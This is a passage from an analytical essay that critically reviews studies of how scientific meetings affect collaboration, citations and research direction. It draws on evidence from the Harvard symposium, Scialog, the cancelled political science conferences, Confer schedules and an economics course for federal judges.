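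Lane and colleagues emphasise the results they found by dividing the pairs according to how similar the two scientists already were. Among pairs whose earlier papers had a moderate number of keywords in common (3 to 11), those who talked went on to share more new keywords, 7.7% instead of 4.1%, or about as many as one paper has. Pairs with very little or a great deal in common showed no measurable gain. If they talked, pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped wrote an estimated 1.2 more papers together, while pairs in the same area wrote about one fewer and cited each other less. Lane and colleagues suggest that people need enough common ground to understand each other, but start to see each other as rivals when they have too much.

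That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Partial overlap was possible only if somebody's project spanned two areas, such as neurology and endocrinology. Only 1.9% of pairs, about 300, met this condition, and roughly 80 of those shared a room. The 95% range for the 1.2 papers runs from −0.2 to 2.6. Lane and colleagues tested two kinds of similarity against three outcomes, and three of the six results were significant at the 5% level, all narrowly. In the working-paper version a year earlier, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2019) reported that similarity had no direct effect on knowledge creation.

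The effect sizes are also doubtful. Lane and colleagues used the room lottery as an instrument for conversation. Sharing a room raised the chance of a recorded conversation by about 13 percentage points, so this method multiplies the room's effect by about eight. It assumes that a room could influence people only through recorded conversations, and not through, say, a poster they read or a discussion they overheard. For pairs in the same clinical area, the model predicts that a conversation reduces the number of citations between them from 0.9 to −2.2, which is impossible. Comparing rooms directly doesn't require that assumption and also shows fewer citations within a clinical area, by about 0.4 per pair, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

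Lane and colleagues also suggest that the symposium influenced what people worked on. Among the few pairs that published together, those from the same room were more likely to publish in journals on advanced imaging (21%, against 6% for different-room pairs). The lottery made the rooms comparable but not the pairs that went on to publish, so the difference could reflect which pairs formed rather than anyone changing direction.

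Longer meetings had a similar result. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* tested week-long workshops called Innovation Labs on early-career researchers in medicine. Those offered a place reported more grant proposals than the control group. But the workshops did not measurably improve the main outcomes, the size of the researchers' collaboration networks and their readiness to collaborate. This may be because the researchers were already keen to collaborate.

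### Groups of four at Scialog

Scialog meetings give people much closer contact than the Harvard rooms did. About 50 early-career scientists and ten senior ones spend three days together on a topic such as energy storage. The organisers assign them to discussions of around ten people and to small groups of three or four. At the end, participants form teams of two to four and write proposals, and the Research Corporation for Science Advancement funds five to eight of them.

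Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021), in *Catalyzing collaborations*, studied the first meeting in each of four Scialog series, with 254 participants and 4,897 pairs who could have formed a team. To compare sessions of different sizes, they calculated effective time by doubling a session's length and dividing by the number of people in it. By this measure, 30 minutes in a group of four counts as 15 minutes, and 75 minutes in a group of twelve counts as 12.5. Pairs who went on to write a proposal together had spent 63% more effective time together than pairs who did not, a difference equal to an extra 15 minutes in a group of four.

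The 63% figure measures the time collaborators had spent together, not how many more collaborations that time produced. It also doesn't show that time together caused the collaborations, because an algorithm assigned the groups using information about the participants. The algorithm mixed disciplines, methods and genders, separated people who already had professional connections, and tried to give everyone new groupmates in each session. If it happened to group well-matched people, they might have collaborated even without the extra time together.

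Zajdela and colleagues tested this at one of the meetings, where the organisers had picked one of many about equally good schedules produced by the algorithm. The researchers combined the 50 best sets of small groups with the 50 best sets of larger discussions, giving 2,500 schedules that the organisers could have used. They then calculated how much time the pairs who actually collaborated would have spent together under each schedule. If time together had no effect, the real schedule should have given these pairs a typical amount. Instead, it gave them more time together than over 99% of the alternatives, and the only schedules that gave them more had exactly the same small groups.

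This is good evidence that the small groups caused some of the collaborations, but it is weaker than the paper's significance test implies. The test gives a probability below one in 100,000 of such a result by chance, but the 2,500 schedules contain only 50 different sets of small groups, so the real set would come first about one time in 50 even if the groups had no effect. The argument also assumes that the organisers did not choose the final schedule because they expected certain people to get on well.

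Among pairs who had not known each other before this meeting, roughly 13 in 100 of those who shared a small group made a joint proposal, against fewer than 2 in 100 of those who could have shared one but did not. The odds were 0.15 and 0.017, a difference that Zajdela and colleagues describe as a multiplication by 8.7. The Harvard rooms raised the rate by about an eighth of one percentage point. The effect could be larger at Scialog because its groups have four people instead of 33, because group members have to talk to one another, or because there are far fewer potential partners at the meeting.

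*Higher-order interactions* tests whether three people have to meet together to form a team of three. Half an hour in a group of three was associated with 22 times higher odds that those three would apply together. The same amount of effective time between only two of them was associated with 2.4 times higher odds. But teams of three were rare, with 52 formed out of more than 113,000 possible trios. The starting odds in the model are about one in 20,000, and 22 times that is still only about one in 900. The paper does not claim that these associations are causal.

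### A model of how a pair forms

Zajdela and colleagues also built a mathematical model of what happens between two people during a meeting. In its simplest form, the probability P that the pair will collaborate changes over time according to

dP/dt = S × i × (1 − P) − W × (1 − i) × P

where i is how intensely the two are interacting, from 0 when they are apart to 1 when they are alone together. In a group of N people, i is 2 divided by N. The first term increases P while they interact, at a rate set by S, and has less effect as P approaches 1. The second term reduces P at a rate set by W, most strongly when they are apart.

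If the two stayed in the same group for long enough, P would settle where the terms cancel out, at S × i ÷ (S × i + W × (1 − i)). In one illustration, Zajdela and colleagues set S to 0.5 and W to 1, so P would settle at one in three in a group of four and one in eleven in a group of twelve. But once the session ends, i drops to zero and P falls back towards zero.

To give the pair a memory, the full model has two levels at which P can rest, with a barrier between them, so P behaves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys. In the paper's illustration, the valleys are at 0.1 and 0.6 and the barrier is at 0.35. Interaction moves both valleys to higher values of P and lowers the barrier. Above a critical intensity, the low valley disappears and P starts to move towards the high one. If P has reached 0.30 when the session ends, it falls back to 0.1, but if it has reached 0.40, it settles at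 0.6 and stays there until the teams form. The name "catalysis model" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst lowers the barrier to a reaction.

This model predicts something different from the simple one. With the illustrative values, a group of four reaches the critical intensity but a group of twelve never does, so two strangers in the larger group would remain in the low valley however long they sat there. An organiser who believed the model would therefore move time from large discussions to small ones, even if total effective time stayed the same.

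Zajdela and colleagues compared the model with seven simpler ones, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The model scored best at all four meetings. They also simulated how the number of collaborations rises with interaction, and 84 of 85 data points fell within the model's 95% range. But they fitted the parameters separately to each meeting and then checked the model against the same data. Each meeting had only about 45 to 75 collaborating pairs, few for a model with this many parameters. At the astrophysics meeting, where participants already knew one another best, a formula based only on prior acquaintance did nearly as well. A stricter test would fit the model to some meetings and use it to predict the teams at another.

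### What the grants do to the result

Scialog pays for teams that form at the meeting, so participants come expecting to write a proposal with somebody there. The participant counts in *Higher-order interactions* show that at three of the four meetings at least nine in ten joined a team. If nearly everyone is going to find a partner, the small groups can hardly increase the number of people who do, and they mainly affect which partner each person finds. Part of the 8.7 may therefore be displacement, as when Tomas turned down Li in the invented example.

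Organisers may still want that influence, for example to get chemists working with biologists. Zajdela and colleagues found no significant effect of interaction on whether a proposal won funding, so there is no sign that assigned groups led to better proposals. They acknowledge that Scialog is not representative of conferences, because it exists to create collaborations and offers money for them. The Harvard symposium also offered grants. Neither study shows what effect well-designed small groups would have at a meeting where people could leave without agreeing to anything.

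### The same groups on a screen

When Scialog moved online in 2020, it kept its assigned groups. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024) compares five online and four in-person meetings held between 2015 and 2021, with 573 participants. According to RCSA, the foundation that runs Scialog, time in assigned groups had a similar effect on team formation in both formats, which surprised Zajdela. But the online meetings were about half as effective at connecting participants beyond the teams they formed.

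Online meetings may still produce fewer collaborations overall, because the similar effect is for time in assigned groups, and people who meet in person can also find partners at meals. Richard Wiener, who led the creation of Scialog, thinks assigned groups played a bigger role online because there was so little informal contact. The organisers tried an online happy hour, but participants were tired after a day of video calls and few wanted to come. Earlier research cited in *The power of social talk* found that people on video calls struggle to take turns and pick up cues such as tone of voice, which would hurt casual conversation more than a discussion with a facilitator.

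RCSA says 80% of participants in online meetings submitted a proposal, compared with 88% in person. That gap is hard to interpret. The online meetings lasted two days instead of three, which may have reduced submissions, but participants had a week to write their proposals instead of doing it on the spot, which may have increased them. The online meetings also took place during the pandemic, when scientists had few other chances to meet new people and may have been more willing to team up with whoever was in their group. Three of the paper's co-authors worked for the foundation, which gives them unusually detailed records but also an interest in showing that its meetings work.

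The study also covers more than 250,000 pairs of speakers at the American Physical Society's March Meetings, which attract about 10,000 people. Here too, online and in-person meetings had similar results. Scialog was much more effective than the physics meetings at creating collaborations. RCSA presents this as a difference between small and large meetings, but it could equally come from Scialog's grants, which the March Meeting does not offer.

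Counting teams could also miss differences in what the teams do. When cheaper flights made it easier for chemists to visit each other, Catalini and colleagues found more novel projects and more projects that combined skills from different subfields or needed specialised equipment. If meeting in person mainly affects what kind of project people take on, the two formats could produce the same number of proposals but quite different research. Zajdela suggests that online meetings may have an advantage here, since people may be less inclined to choose partners similar to themselves. Testing either idea would require following the Scialog teams' papers for several years.

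Scialog returned to meeting in person in 2022, but it now tells participants in advance who will be in their small groups. Andrew Feig, one of its directors, says participants look one another up and think about possible partnerships before they arrive. This may make the groups more productive, but later data will combine the effect of the conversations with the effect of preparing for them.

Larger conferences that moved online could not rely on assigned groups of four. *A report on the first virtual PLDI conference* (2020) describes a survey suggesting that this leading programming languages conference reached a much larger audience than usual when it went online, but that each participant was less engaged. One author reported getting more discussion of a paper through written questions than at many ordinary conferences. It is hard to find a co-author in a large, distracted audience, but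 such an audience could still help a paper's ideas spread.

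## The spread of ideas through talks

*Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2022) suggests that diffusion, the uptake of ideas by others, may be the most important thing academic conferences do. If so, studies that count only new co-authors miss much of the benefit.

### What a citation shows

Most people who measure the spread of ideas count citations, but Ruth, the fictional biochemist, might cite a paper that didn't influence her or leave out one that did. A citation also doesn't show how the person citing the paper found it. In an earlier study that Teplitskiy and colleagues mention, most of a random sample of citations began with a search in a database such as Google Scholar. So someone who cites a paper after hearing a talk about it might have found it anyway.

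After a conference, researchers can check whether anyone cites a paper or whether a particular listener does. The first method covers all readers, including those who did not attend, but a paper may gain citations because its author improved it after the talk. The second comes closer to measuring the effect of hearing a talk. But a listener who cites a paper because of a talk may leave out another on the same subject, so total citations need not rise.

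### Papers without an audience

The political science meeting that the hurricane cancelled in 2012 left about 3,000 papers without an audience. De Leon and McQuillin asked whether these papers later received fewer citations. Like Campos and colleagues, they used the Midwest meeting as the unaffected group. The programmes of both meetings from 2009 to 2012 listed 29,142 papers. They collected download counts for all of these, but citation counts for only about a fifth of the Midwest papers and every paper from the other meeting, 15,144 in total.

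Four years after the cancelled meeting, 14.5% of its papers had at least one citation on Google Scholar. The main regression estimates that the cancellation lowered this share by 5.7 percentage points, so about 20% would have had a citation if the meeting had gone ahead. That difference is roughly 170 papers. De Leon and McQuillin describe it as a gain of about 40% from holding a conference, which is 5.7 divided by 14.5. Dividing by the 20% gives a loss of 28%. The standard error is 2.8 points, so the 95% range runs from almost zero to about 11 points.

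A single citation shows little influence, and the evidence is weaker for higher citation counts. After four years, the estimated loss in the share of papers with at least five citations is 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2. This could be chance, but a real loss of that size would be large, since only 9% of all the papers reached five citations. We therefore can't tell whether conferences help papers become influential or only help them get a first citation.

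Presenting a paper also led to between four and seven more downloads over three years from the server where social scientists post drafts. The increase is small in absolute terms but large relative to the average of about nine downloads per paper, which is low because fewer than one in ten papers were on the server.

The table shows how the citation estimates change when de Leon and McQuillin use different comparisons. Rows marked "same author" compare papers by one person at different meetings, which removes any lasting differences between authors (economists call this author fixed effects). "Matched papers" are papers from the cancelled series and Midwest papers that the researchers could pair because they were from the same year and their authors had similar records.

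| Change after the cancellation, in percentage points | At least one citation after two years | At least one citation after four years | At least five citations after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | −3.3 | −5.7* | −2.3 |
| All papers, same author | −8.2* | −9.1* | −3.6 |
| Matched papers | −3.9 | −4.7 | −1.2 |
| Matched papers, same author | −12.7* | −8.8 | −6.5 |

An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level. All twelve estimates are negative, which is reassuring, but their sizes vary a lot. Matching discards more than half of the papers, so the plain matched estimates are less precise than the main ones, though about the same size. Among matched papers, the loss after two years is significant only in comparisons of papers by the same author, and the loss after four years isn't significant even then.

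Comparing papers by the same author raises the two-year loss among matched papers from 3.9 to 12.7 points, which is odd because only 11% of all the papers had a citation by then. De Leon and McQuillin suggest that the 2012 programme may have contained more authors who usually attract citations. If so, the simpler comparisons understate the loss, but they also wrongly assume that the 2012 authors were similar to those in earlier years.

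The researchers also found only 27% of all the papers on Google Scholar two years after the 2012 meetings, and they counted the rest as having no citations. Conference papers in political science are usually drafts. Some authors had presumably abandoned their paper, but others may have changed its title or added a co-author, and the search accepted a match only if the list of authors was exactly the same. If a conference led to a rewritten paper or a new co-author, the search may have missed the paper, so the true effect of the conference could be larger than the estimate.

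### Better papers or better-known papers

De Leon and McQuillin consider two ways a conference could bring a paper more citations. The first, which they call advertisement, is that people may hear about a paper they would otherwise have missed. The second, maturation, is that the paper may improve, or reach the point where its author makes it public, because the author had to present it and received comments. The cancellation removed only part of each effect, because the association sent every participant a printed programme listing the titles, and authors had prepared their talks before the storm arrived.

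Two years later, papers from the cancelled meeting were about six percentage points less likely to be on Google Scholar in any form, which points to maturation. People can hardly cite a paper that never appears online. The researchers found 27% of all papers, and 11% of all papers had at least one citation after two years, so about 40% of those they found had been cited. If the missing papers would have been cited at the same rate, they account for roughly 2.4 percentage points (40% of six) of the 3.3-point loss in the main estimate. Much of the early effect could therefore come from authors who never finished or posted their papers.

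To test whether conferences advertise papers, de Leon and McQuillin checked who had cited each one. Advertising should bring extra citations mainly from people who attended, whereas improvements to a paper should bring more citations from everyone. Comparing papers by the same author, they found that the cancellation lowered the chance of a citation from another participant by 5.3 points and from an outsider by 7.6 points. Each drop is about 45% of the usual rate for that group, so there is no sign that participants were especially responsive. The chance of a citation from somebody in the same session fell by 2.4 points, slightly more than the usual rate of 2.1%. A chance can't fall below zero, so this estimate is clearly imprecise, but there is a hint that a few people in the room do cite a paper they hear.

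Only the result for outsiders is significant at the 5% level, and without the same-author comparison none of the three results is. The test also cannot fully separate maturation from advertisement. A participant who hears a good talk may recommend the paper to colleagues who did not attend, and their citations would look like maturation. A discussant may cite a paper because her own comments improved it, which would look like advertisement.

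De Leon and McQuillin also found that the cancellation lowered the chance of getting any citation by 7.1 points among authors whose earlier work had no citations. Among authors who already had some, the clearest loss was in citations from people in the same session, which fell by 4.0 points. They conclude that less established authors gain from improving their papers, while better-known authors gain from advertising them to people in the room.

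This is plausible, but the two groups may not differ. The estimated drop in established authors' chance of being cited at all was 4.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.0, so the true drop could easily have been as large as the beginners'. The researchers report 70 estimates of this kind for different groups and outcomes. Nine are significant at the 5% level, compared with the three or four expected by chance if the cancellation had no effect.

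Other evidence on maturation comes from economics. Minondo (2020), in *Comments are welcome*, studied 685 published papers by recent economics PhDs. He used the acknowledgements to count the people who commented on each paper and the seminars and conferences where the author presented it. Papers with more comments and more seminars appeared in better journals, but conference presentations made no difference once he took comments and seminars into account. This seems to count against maturation, although some commenters may have first heard the paper at a conference, in which case the adjustment removes part of the conference's effect. Every paper in his sample had been published in a journal, so he could not see whether presenting a paper helps its author finish it.

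### Talks that clash

Computer science conferences offer a cleaner test of what hearing a talk does, because the papers are already final and available online. Audience comments can't improve them, so extra citations must come from people learning about a paper or paying more attention to it. Teplitskiy and colleagues studied data from Confer, a scheduling app that 25 such conferences used between 2013 and 2020. Attendees "Liked" the talks that interested them, and the app made each person a timetable. The January 2024 version of the study, which revised earlier figures, covers 2,481 attendees and 83,726 Likes.

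People often like two talks that take place at the same time. Suppose Ruth likes a talk on imaging and nothing else in its slot, while Tomas likes the same talk and another one across the corridor. Ruth is free to hear the imaging talk, and Tomas has about an even chance of doing so. Both of them can read the paper online. If people in Ruth's position later cite the paper more often than people in Tomas's, the talk probably made the difference. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate this with the regression

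Cited = τ ÷ (clashes + 1) + paper's usual rate + attendee's usual rate + error

where Cited is 1 if the attendee later cites the paper and 0 otherwise, and τ is the effect of being completely free to hear the talk. One clash halves the effect and two clashes cut it to a third. The usual rates account for some papers being more popular than others and for some people citing more than others.

According to this model, attendees with no chance of hearing a talk would have cited 2.4% of the papers they liked within two years. Those who were free to go cited 3.9%, which is 1.5 percentage points (62.5%) more. This gap grew to 2.4 points after five years, whereas it would have closed if talks only led people to cite papers sooner. After nine years the estimate is smaller and no longer statistically significant, but only the 2013 conferences are old enough to be included in it.

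People who come for one talk often stay for the rest of the session. Attendees who were free to go to a session cited 0.9% of the papers in it that they had not marked as liked, compared with 0.4% for those who were not free, a relative increase of 125%. Teplitskiy and colleagues call this serendipitous diffusion, and they call the spread of papers that people had planned to hear about intentional diffusion.

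To compare the two, they added up the expected effect for every pair of attendee and paper, allowing for clashes. This gives about 935 extra citations of liked papers and 410 of the others, so 30.5% of the extra citations were unplanned. That share is uncertain because the 0.5-point effect has a standard error of about 0.1. Using the ends of the effect's 95% range gives an unplanned share of about 21% to 38%.

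The effects are also small for each person. The 1,345 extra citations among 2,481 attendees are about one for every two people over two years. Teplitskiy and colleagues didn't observe who went to which talk, so their estimates are intention-to-treat effects, and hearing a talk probably has a larger effect. They also didn't check whether the extra citations replaced citations of other papers.

### Are the clashes random?

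The design assumes that it is a matter of luck whether a talk clashes with something else an attendee likes. Organisers can put famous speakers in quiet slots without biasing the result, because the regression accounts for each paper's usual citation rate. The assumption would fail if clashes depended on how much a particular person cared about a particular paper. For example, Ruth might be so keen on the imaging talk that she removes everything else from that slot, and she would probably have cited the paper anyway. Organisers might also avoid scheduling similar papers against each other, so that people have fewer clashes within their own specialty.

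In one of two checks, Teplitskiy and colleagues accounted for how close each paper was to the attendee's own work and whether the attendee and an author shared an institution. Both factors strongly predict citations, but accounting for them left the estimates at 1.5 and 0.5 points. This is good evidence that scheduling within specialties doesn't explain the results.

In the other check, they dropped every case without a clash, since those include the slots that a keen attendee would have cleared. This should have lowered the estimates if cleared slots had inflated them, but the estimates rose from 1.5 to 4.3 points for liked papers and from 0.5 to 1.8 points for the others.

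The researchers take this as support for their assumption. It does make cleared slots an unlikely explanation, but if the model were right, the estimates should have stayed about the same. The new estimate for liked papers has a 95% range of roughly 1.9 to 6.7 points, which excludes the original 1.5. An effect of 4.3 points would also be larger than the share of liked papers that attendees cited at all (3.5%). Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that younger researchers like more talks, and so have more clashes, and that they also gain more from hearing talks.

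Another explanation would be worse for the study. Liking a talk takes no effort, so somebody who likes four talks in one slot may be less interested in each than somebody who likes two. The regression accounts for how freely a person likes talks in general, but not in a particular slot. People with more clashes might therefore cite less because they were less interested, even if talks had no effect. The check on closeness to the attendee's own work makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

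 A conference could settle the question by drawing lots to decide which sessions run at the same time.

### Papers close to the listener's own work

Teplitskiy and colleagues also asked which papers gained. To measure how much two papers differ in content, or their semantic distance, they used a language model that turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar lists. For each attendee, they averaged the distance between a conference paper and everything the attendee had published in the previous five years, and split these averages into quarters.

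| Gain from being free to hear the talk, in percentage points | Papers the attendee liked | Other papers in the same session |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest quarter | +2.7* | +1.9* |
| Second quarter | +1.8* | +0.5 |
| Third quarter | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Farthest quarter | +1.0 | −0.1 |

For papers that people had not liked, nearly all of the gain comes from the nearest quarter, so the unplanned discoveries at these conferences were mostly papers close to the attendee's own work that the attendee had overlooked. For liked papers, the effect for the farthest quarter is indistinguishable from zero at the 5% level, but it is larger than the effect for the third quarter, and its 95% range reaches about two points.

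People may skip talks far from their own field even when they are free to go, or they may hear them and find nothing to cite. To separate these explanations, Teplitskiy and colleagues assumed that people choose a session for the papers they like. They then compared the unliked papers, holding constant how close the liked papers in the same session were. The gain was still 2.4 points in the nearest quarter and 0.1 in the farthest, so skipped talks don't seem to be the whole explanation. But for this test they had to drop the adjustments for each paper's and each attendee's usual rate, which are the main reason to trust the design.

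They conclude that events meant to bring disciplines together will probably do very little to spread ideas. This goes further than their evidence. Even the quarter of papers farthest from an attendee's work were presented at the same computer science conference, and most of the data come from two conferences on how people use computers. People also rarely cite work far from their own, so even if a talk doubled everybody's chance of citing a paper, the gain in percentage points would be smallest for distant papers. Somebody who borrows a general idea from a distant field may also have no reason to cite the talk it came from.

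### Committees, panels and companies

*Conference Presentations and Academic Publishing* (Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera, 2019) compares 4,045 papers presented at three leading economics conferences between 2006 and 2012 with 55,125 other papers by people who had presented at one of the conferences. The presented papers received about twice as many citations a month (0.31 against 0.16). Gorodnichenko and colleagues say that committees don't select papers at random and that their study cannot isolate a causal effect.

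Their results on publication show how much selection can matter. Presented papers were 14.7 percentage points more likely to appear in a journal. The gap shrank to 3.5 points after the researchers accounted for each paper's number of authors and versions, and it became slightly negative with all their controls.

With similar controls, they report that presented papers received about 4% more citations a month and at least 9% more abstract views. The 4% probably understates the difference in citations, because it comes from the logarithm of one plus monthly citations and most papers get far less than one citation a month. At the average citation rate for unpresented papers, the coefficient implies about 0.05 extra citations a month, or roughly 30% more.

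Comparing the same paper before and after a conference is more informative. Views of the abstract rose by about 6% in the month of the conference and were still about 4% higher the next month, but citations did not rise significantly afterwards. Gorodnichenko and colleagues point out that citations take a long time to appear. Their data show that a conference leads people to look at a paper, but not that they go on to use it.

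Other studies count citations between pairs of people. Minondo summarises his work with Keith Head and Yao Amber Li on the Joint Mathematics Meetings from 1990 to 2009. Mathematicians were more likely to cite a colleague if both had attended the same conference, and more likely still if they had been in the session where the colleague presented the paper. People in the same session tend to work on the same subject, so some of this difference would probably exist without the meeting.

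In *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*, Tham studied scientists who served together on panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. Tham used differences in when people served, which are less likely to reflect shared interests than people's choice of conference sessions. Serving together led to more citations between two scientists for up to ten years, and the effect grew with the number of times they met. Tham infers that familiarity matters as well as awareness of each other's work, since one meeting should be enough for awareness. But reviewers work on a shared task, unlike most people at a conference, and some may cite a fellow reviewer who could later judge their own application.

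The Harvard symposium is closer to a conference, but its room lottery showed no reliable effect on citations. This may be because participants presented unsolved problems, which gave them less to cite than finished papers would have.

Companies can also learn from talks. Baruffaldi and Poege studied 6,846 computer science conferences held between 1996 and 2010 and the 4,800 companies that took part in at least one. They measured learning by whether a company's patents later cited a paper, which suggests that the company used the research in something it hoped to sell. Using direct flights as the instrument, they found that a company's patents were more likely to cite a paper presented at a conference the company took part in.

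However, the gains were measurable only for companies that presented several papers or that both presented and sponsored the conference. They were larger for companies already active in research and for papers by more productive scientists. Baruffaldi and Poege infer that learning at conferences depends on conversations, and that people with a good reputation have more of them. But they could identify only companies that had an author or a sponsorship on record. A company that sent two engineers to listen would count as absent, so we can't tell whether listening alone would have been enough.

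## Changes in what individual scientists work on

Ruth, the fictional biochemist, can cite a talk on cell imaging in one sentence of an article about antibiotic resistance and study resistance for the rest of her career. Changing her research direction, the mix of topics she works on, takes more effort. She has to read a new literature and learn new methods, and she may publish less while she does. People who call a meeting a turning point often mean this kind of change, but researchers have studied it much less than co-authorship or citation.

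Scientists can change what they work on without changing how much they publish. *Become a better you* (2021), a study of more than 14,000 physicists, reports that those who changed direction more were also more likely to see their citations rise. But physicists who stayed on the same topic published no faster than those who moved into new areas.

Co-authorship and research direction are more closely connected. According to *Collaboration and topic switches in science* (2023), scientists are more likely to start on a new topic if they have already written about something else with people who work on it. If Tomas publishes on implants as well as resistance, writing a resistance paper with him would make Ruth more likely to take up implants later. This supports Emma Zajdela's suggestion that new collaborations also influence what people study. However, the analysis does not account for how similar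 the co-authors' research already was, so some may have taken up the new topic anyway.

### Measuring a change of direction

The simplest way to measure a scientist's research direction is to calculate what share of their papers falls under each topic, using the subject keywords or codes that journals and databases attach to papers. In the invented example below, Ruth went to a meeting about infections on implants, and Ines, a similar biochemist, did not.

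| Invented shares of papers | Resistance | Imaging | Implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, before the meeting | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Ruth, after the meeting | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Ines, before the meeting | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Ines, after the meeting | 60% | 20% | 20% |

A common way to compare two such mixes is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the two mixes have no topic in common:

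Similarity = sum of (share before × share after) ÷ (length before × length after)

The length of a mix is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. For Ruth, the top of the fraction is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.36. Her mix has a length of 0.735 before the meeting and 0.60 after it, so her similarity is 0.36 ÷ (0.735 × 0.60), or 0.82. The same calculation for Ines gives 0.98. Ines's topics changed a little without the meeting, so only the difference between the two similarities can count as evidence that the meeting mattered.

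The similarity score does not measure which subject Ruth moved towards. If the 30 points she moved out of resistance had gone to imaging instead of implants, her similarity would still have been 0.82. Crediting the meeting therefore also requires looking at the share of papers on its subject. That share rose by 30 points for Ruth and 10 for Ines, a difference-in-differences of 20 points.

The result also depends on how finely the database divides topics. If it filed resistance and implants together under microbiology, Ruth's mix would be 80% microbiology and 20% imaging both before and after, and her similarity would be exactly 1. The same problem appears in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026), which compared what 4,181 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) published in 2015–2020 with what they published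 in 2021–2026. Some had moved a large part of their work away from the field's own conferences, and others had not. Using a standard list of about 250 subfields, both groups had a median similarity of about 0.95, but about 74% of the papers fell under a single subfield, artificial intelligence. Sorting the papers by their text into 50 narrower clusters showed that the researchers who had moved had changed topics much more than the others.

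Categories can also be too narrow. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) counts a paper as exploratory if it covers at least one area that the author's recent papers did not. When areas are defined by the full six-digit codes that physicists use to classify their papers, most papers count as exploratory and many scientists seem to explore constantly. The study therefore also measures how far apart two topics are by how often they appear in the same papers.

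Another approach is to compare the texts of papers instead of sorting them into categories. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, used a language model to score how similar the titles and abstracts of a scientist's papers in one year were to those of the scientist's earlier papers. A small set of papers tends to look less similar to a large one, so they drew a random sample from the larger set, the same size as the smaller one, repeated this 1,000 times and took the average. Their score reflects changes of method as well as changes of subject. If Ruth began to predict resistance with a neural network, her new papers would seem less similar to her earlier ones, although she was still asking the same question.

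### No direct test so far

A good test of whether meetings change the direction of research would compare these scores between people who attended a meeting and similar people who did not, and check that both groups' scores had been changing at the same rate before the meeting. Seven searches, three of a preprint archive and four of the open web, had found no such study by October 2026. The searches did not cover PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, so such a study may exist.

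Chai and Freeman suggested that the Gordon conferences influenced research direction, but they didn't compare attendees' topics with those of people who stayed at home. *One for all and all for one* considers topic choice but has no comparison group. Its author, O. Mryglod, compiled records of 42 meetings of a European conference on statistical physics and looked in detail at one French physicist, Bertrand Berche, who had attended 21 of them. Berche had helped run the conference since 2001, so he may have influenced its topics as much as it influenced his. Mryglod calls the conference's effect on Berche's career hypothetical.

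*Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (2013) has a better comparison group but measures collaboration rather than research topics. It compares scientists who attended a small seminar with others who were invited but did not come. In both groups, collaboration increased until the seminar and decreased slightly afterwards, probably because organisers invite people when they are most active. The researchers found no difference between the groups. Comparing attendees with people who declined would be just as useful for studying topics, although invitees choose whether to attend, and those who came already belonged to a more closely connected group.

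*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) measures changes in research direction, but after a grant decision rather than a meeting. It compares scientists who narrowly missed a grant with scientists who narrowly won one, and counts how many keywords each of their later articles shares with their earlier ones. Under three definitions of a popular subject, the narrow losers were not reliably more likely to publish on one. This test is limited, since scientists can change direction without moving to a popular subject. Still, losing a grant matters much more to a young scientist than missing a three-day meeting, and even losing a grant did not clearly push people towards popular subjects.

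The 2012 hurricane offers the most obvious opportunity to test whether conferences change what scientists work on. Campos and colleagues already have the names of the political scientists who were due to attend and many of their later papers. A researcher could measure how much these people's topics changed, and whether they moved closer to the themes of their sessions, then compare the results with those for earlier years and for the Midwest meeting. The effect might be too small to detect, but the comparison would not depend on who chose to attend.

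### Judges, neighbours and a boycott

The best evidence that a short gathering can change what people write comes from a study of judges. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) examined a two-week economics course for American federal judges that ran from 1976 to 1998. The organisers paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel, and about 40% of federal judges had attended by 1990. Ash and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to estimate whether the course made judges' opinions more similar to a list of terms from law and economics, the movement that applies economic analysis to legal questions.

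After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. The organisers admitted judges in the order they applied, and for about a decade the course had more applicants than places, so it is unlikely that judges attended just as they were becoming interested in economics. Ash and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule this out. Some judges also went on to advanced courses, which may account for part of the effect.

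A scientific conference differs from this course in several ways. The judges spent two weeks learning one way of thinking from famous economists, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, while Ruth would hear dozens of short talks by people who disagree with one another. Most of the judges were also new to economics, so they had a lot to learn. And because courts assign cases more or less at random, the judges changed how they reasoned about their cases, not which cases they heard. For a scientist, that would be more like adopting a new method than a new subject.

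Christian Catalini, who also co-wrote the study of cheap flights, studied the effect of having new neighbours at the Jussieu campus in Paris, where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move (*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, 2017). Matt Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, describes the removal as a 17-year effort. Available space limited where each laboratory could go, so scientists had less say than usual over who their neighbours were.

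Catalini concludes that search costs, the effort of finding a suitable partner, affect which scientists work together, while execution costs, the effort of doing the joint work, affect how good the results are. A conference lowers search costs for a few days but does not lower execution costs after it ends. Scientists in neighbouring laboratories can also meet by chance on any working day for months or years, so sharing a campus probably has a much larger effect than attending the same conference. However, Catalini studied joint research, and a laboratory can take on a joint project without changing the rest of its work.

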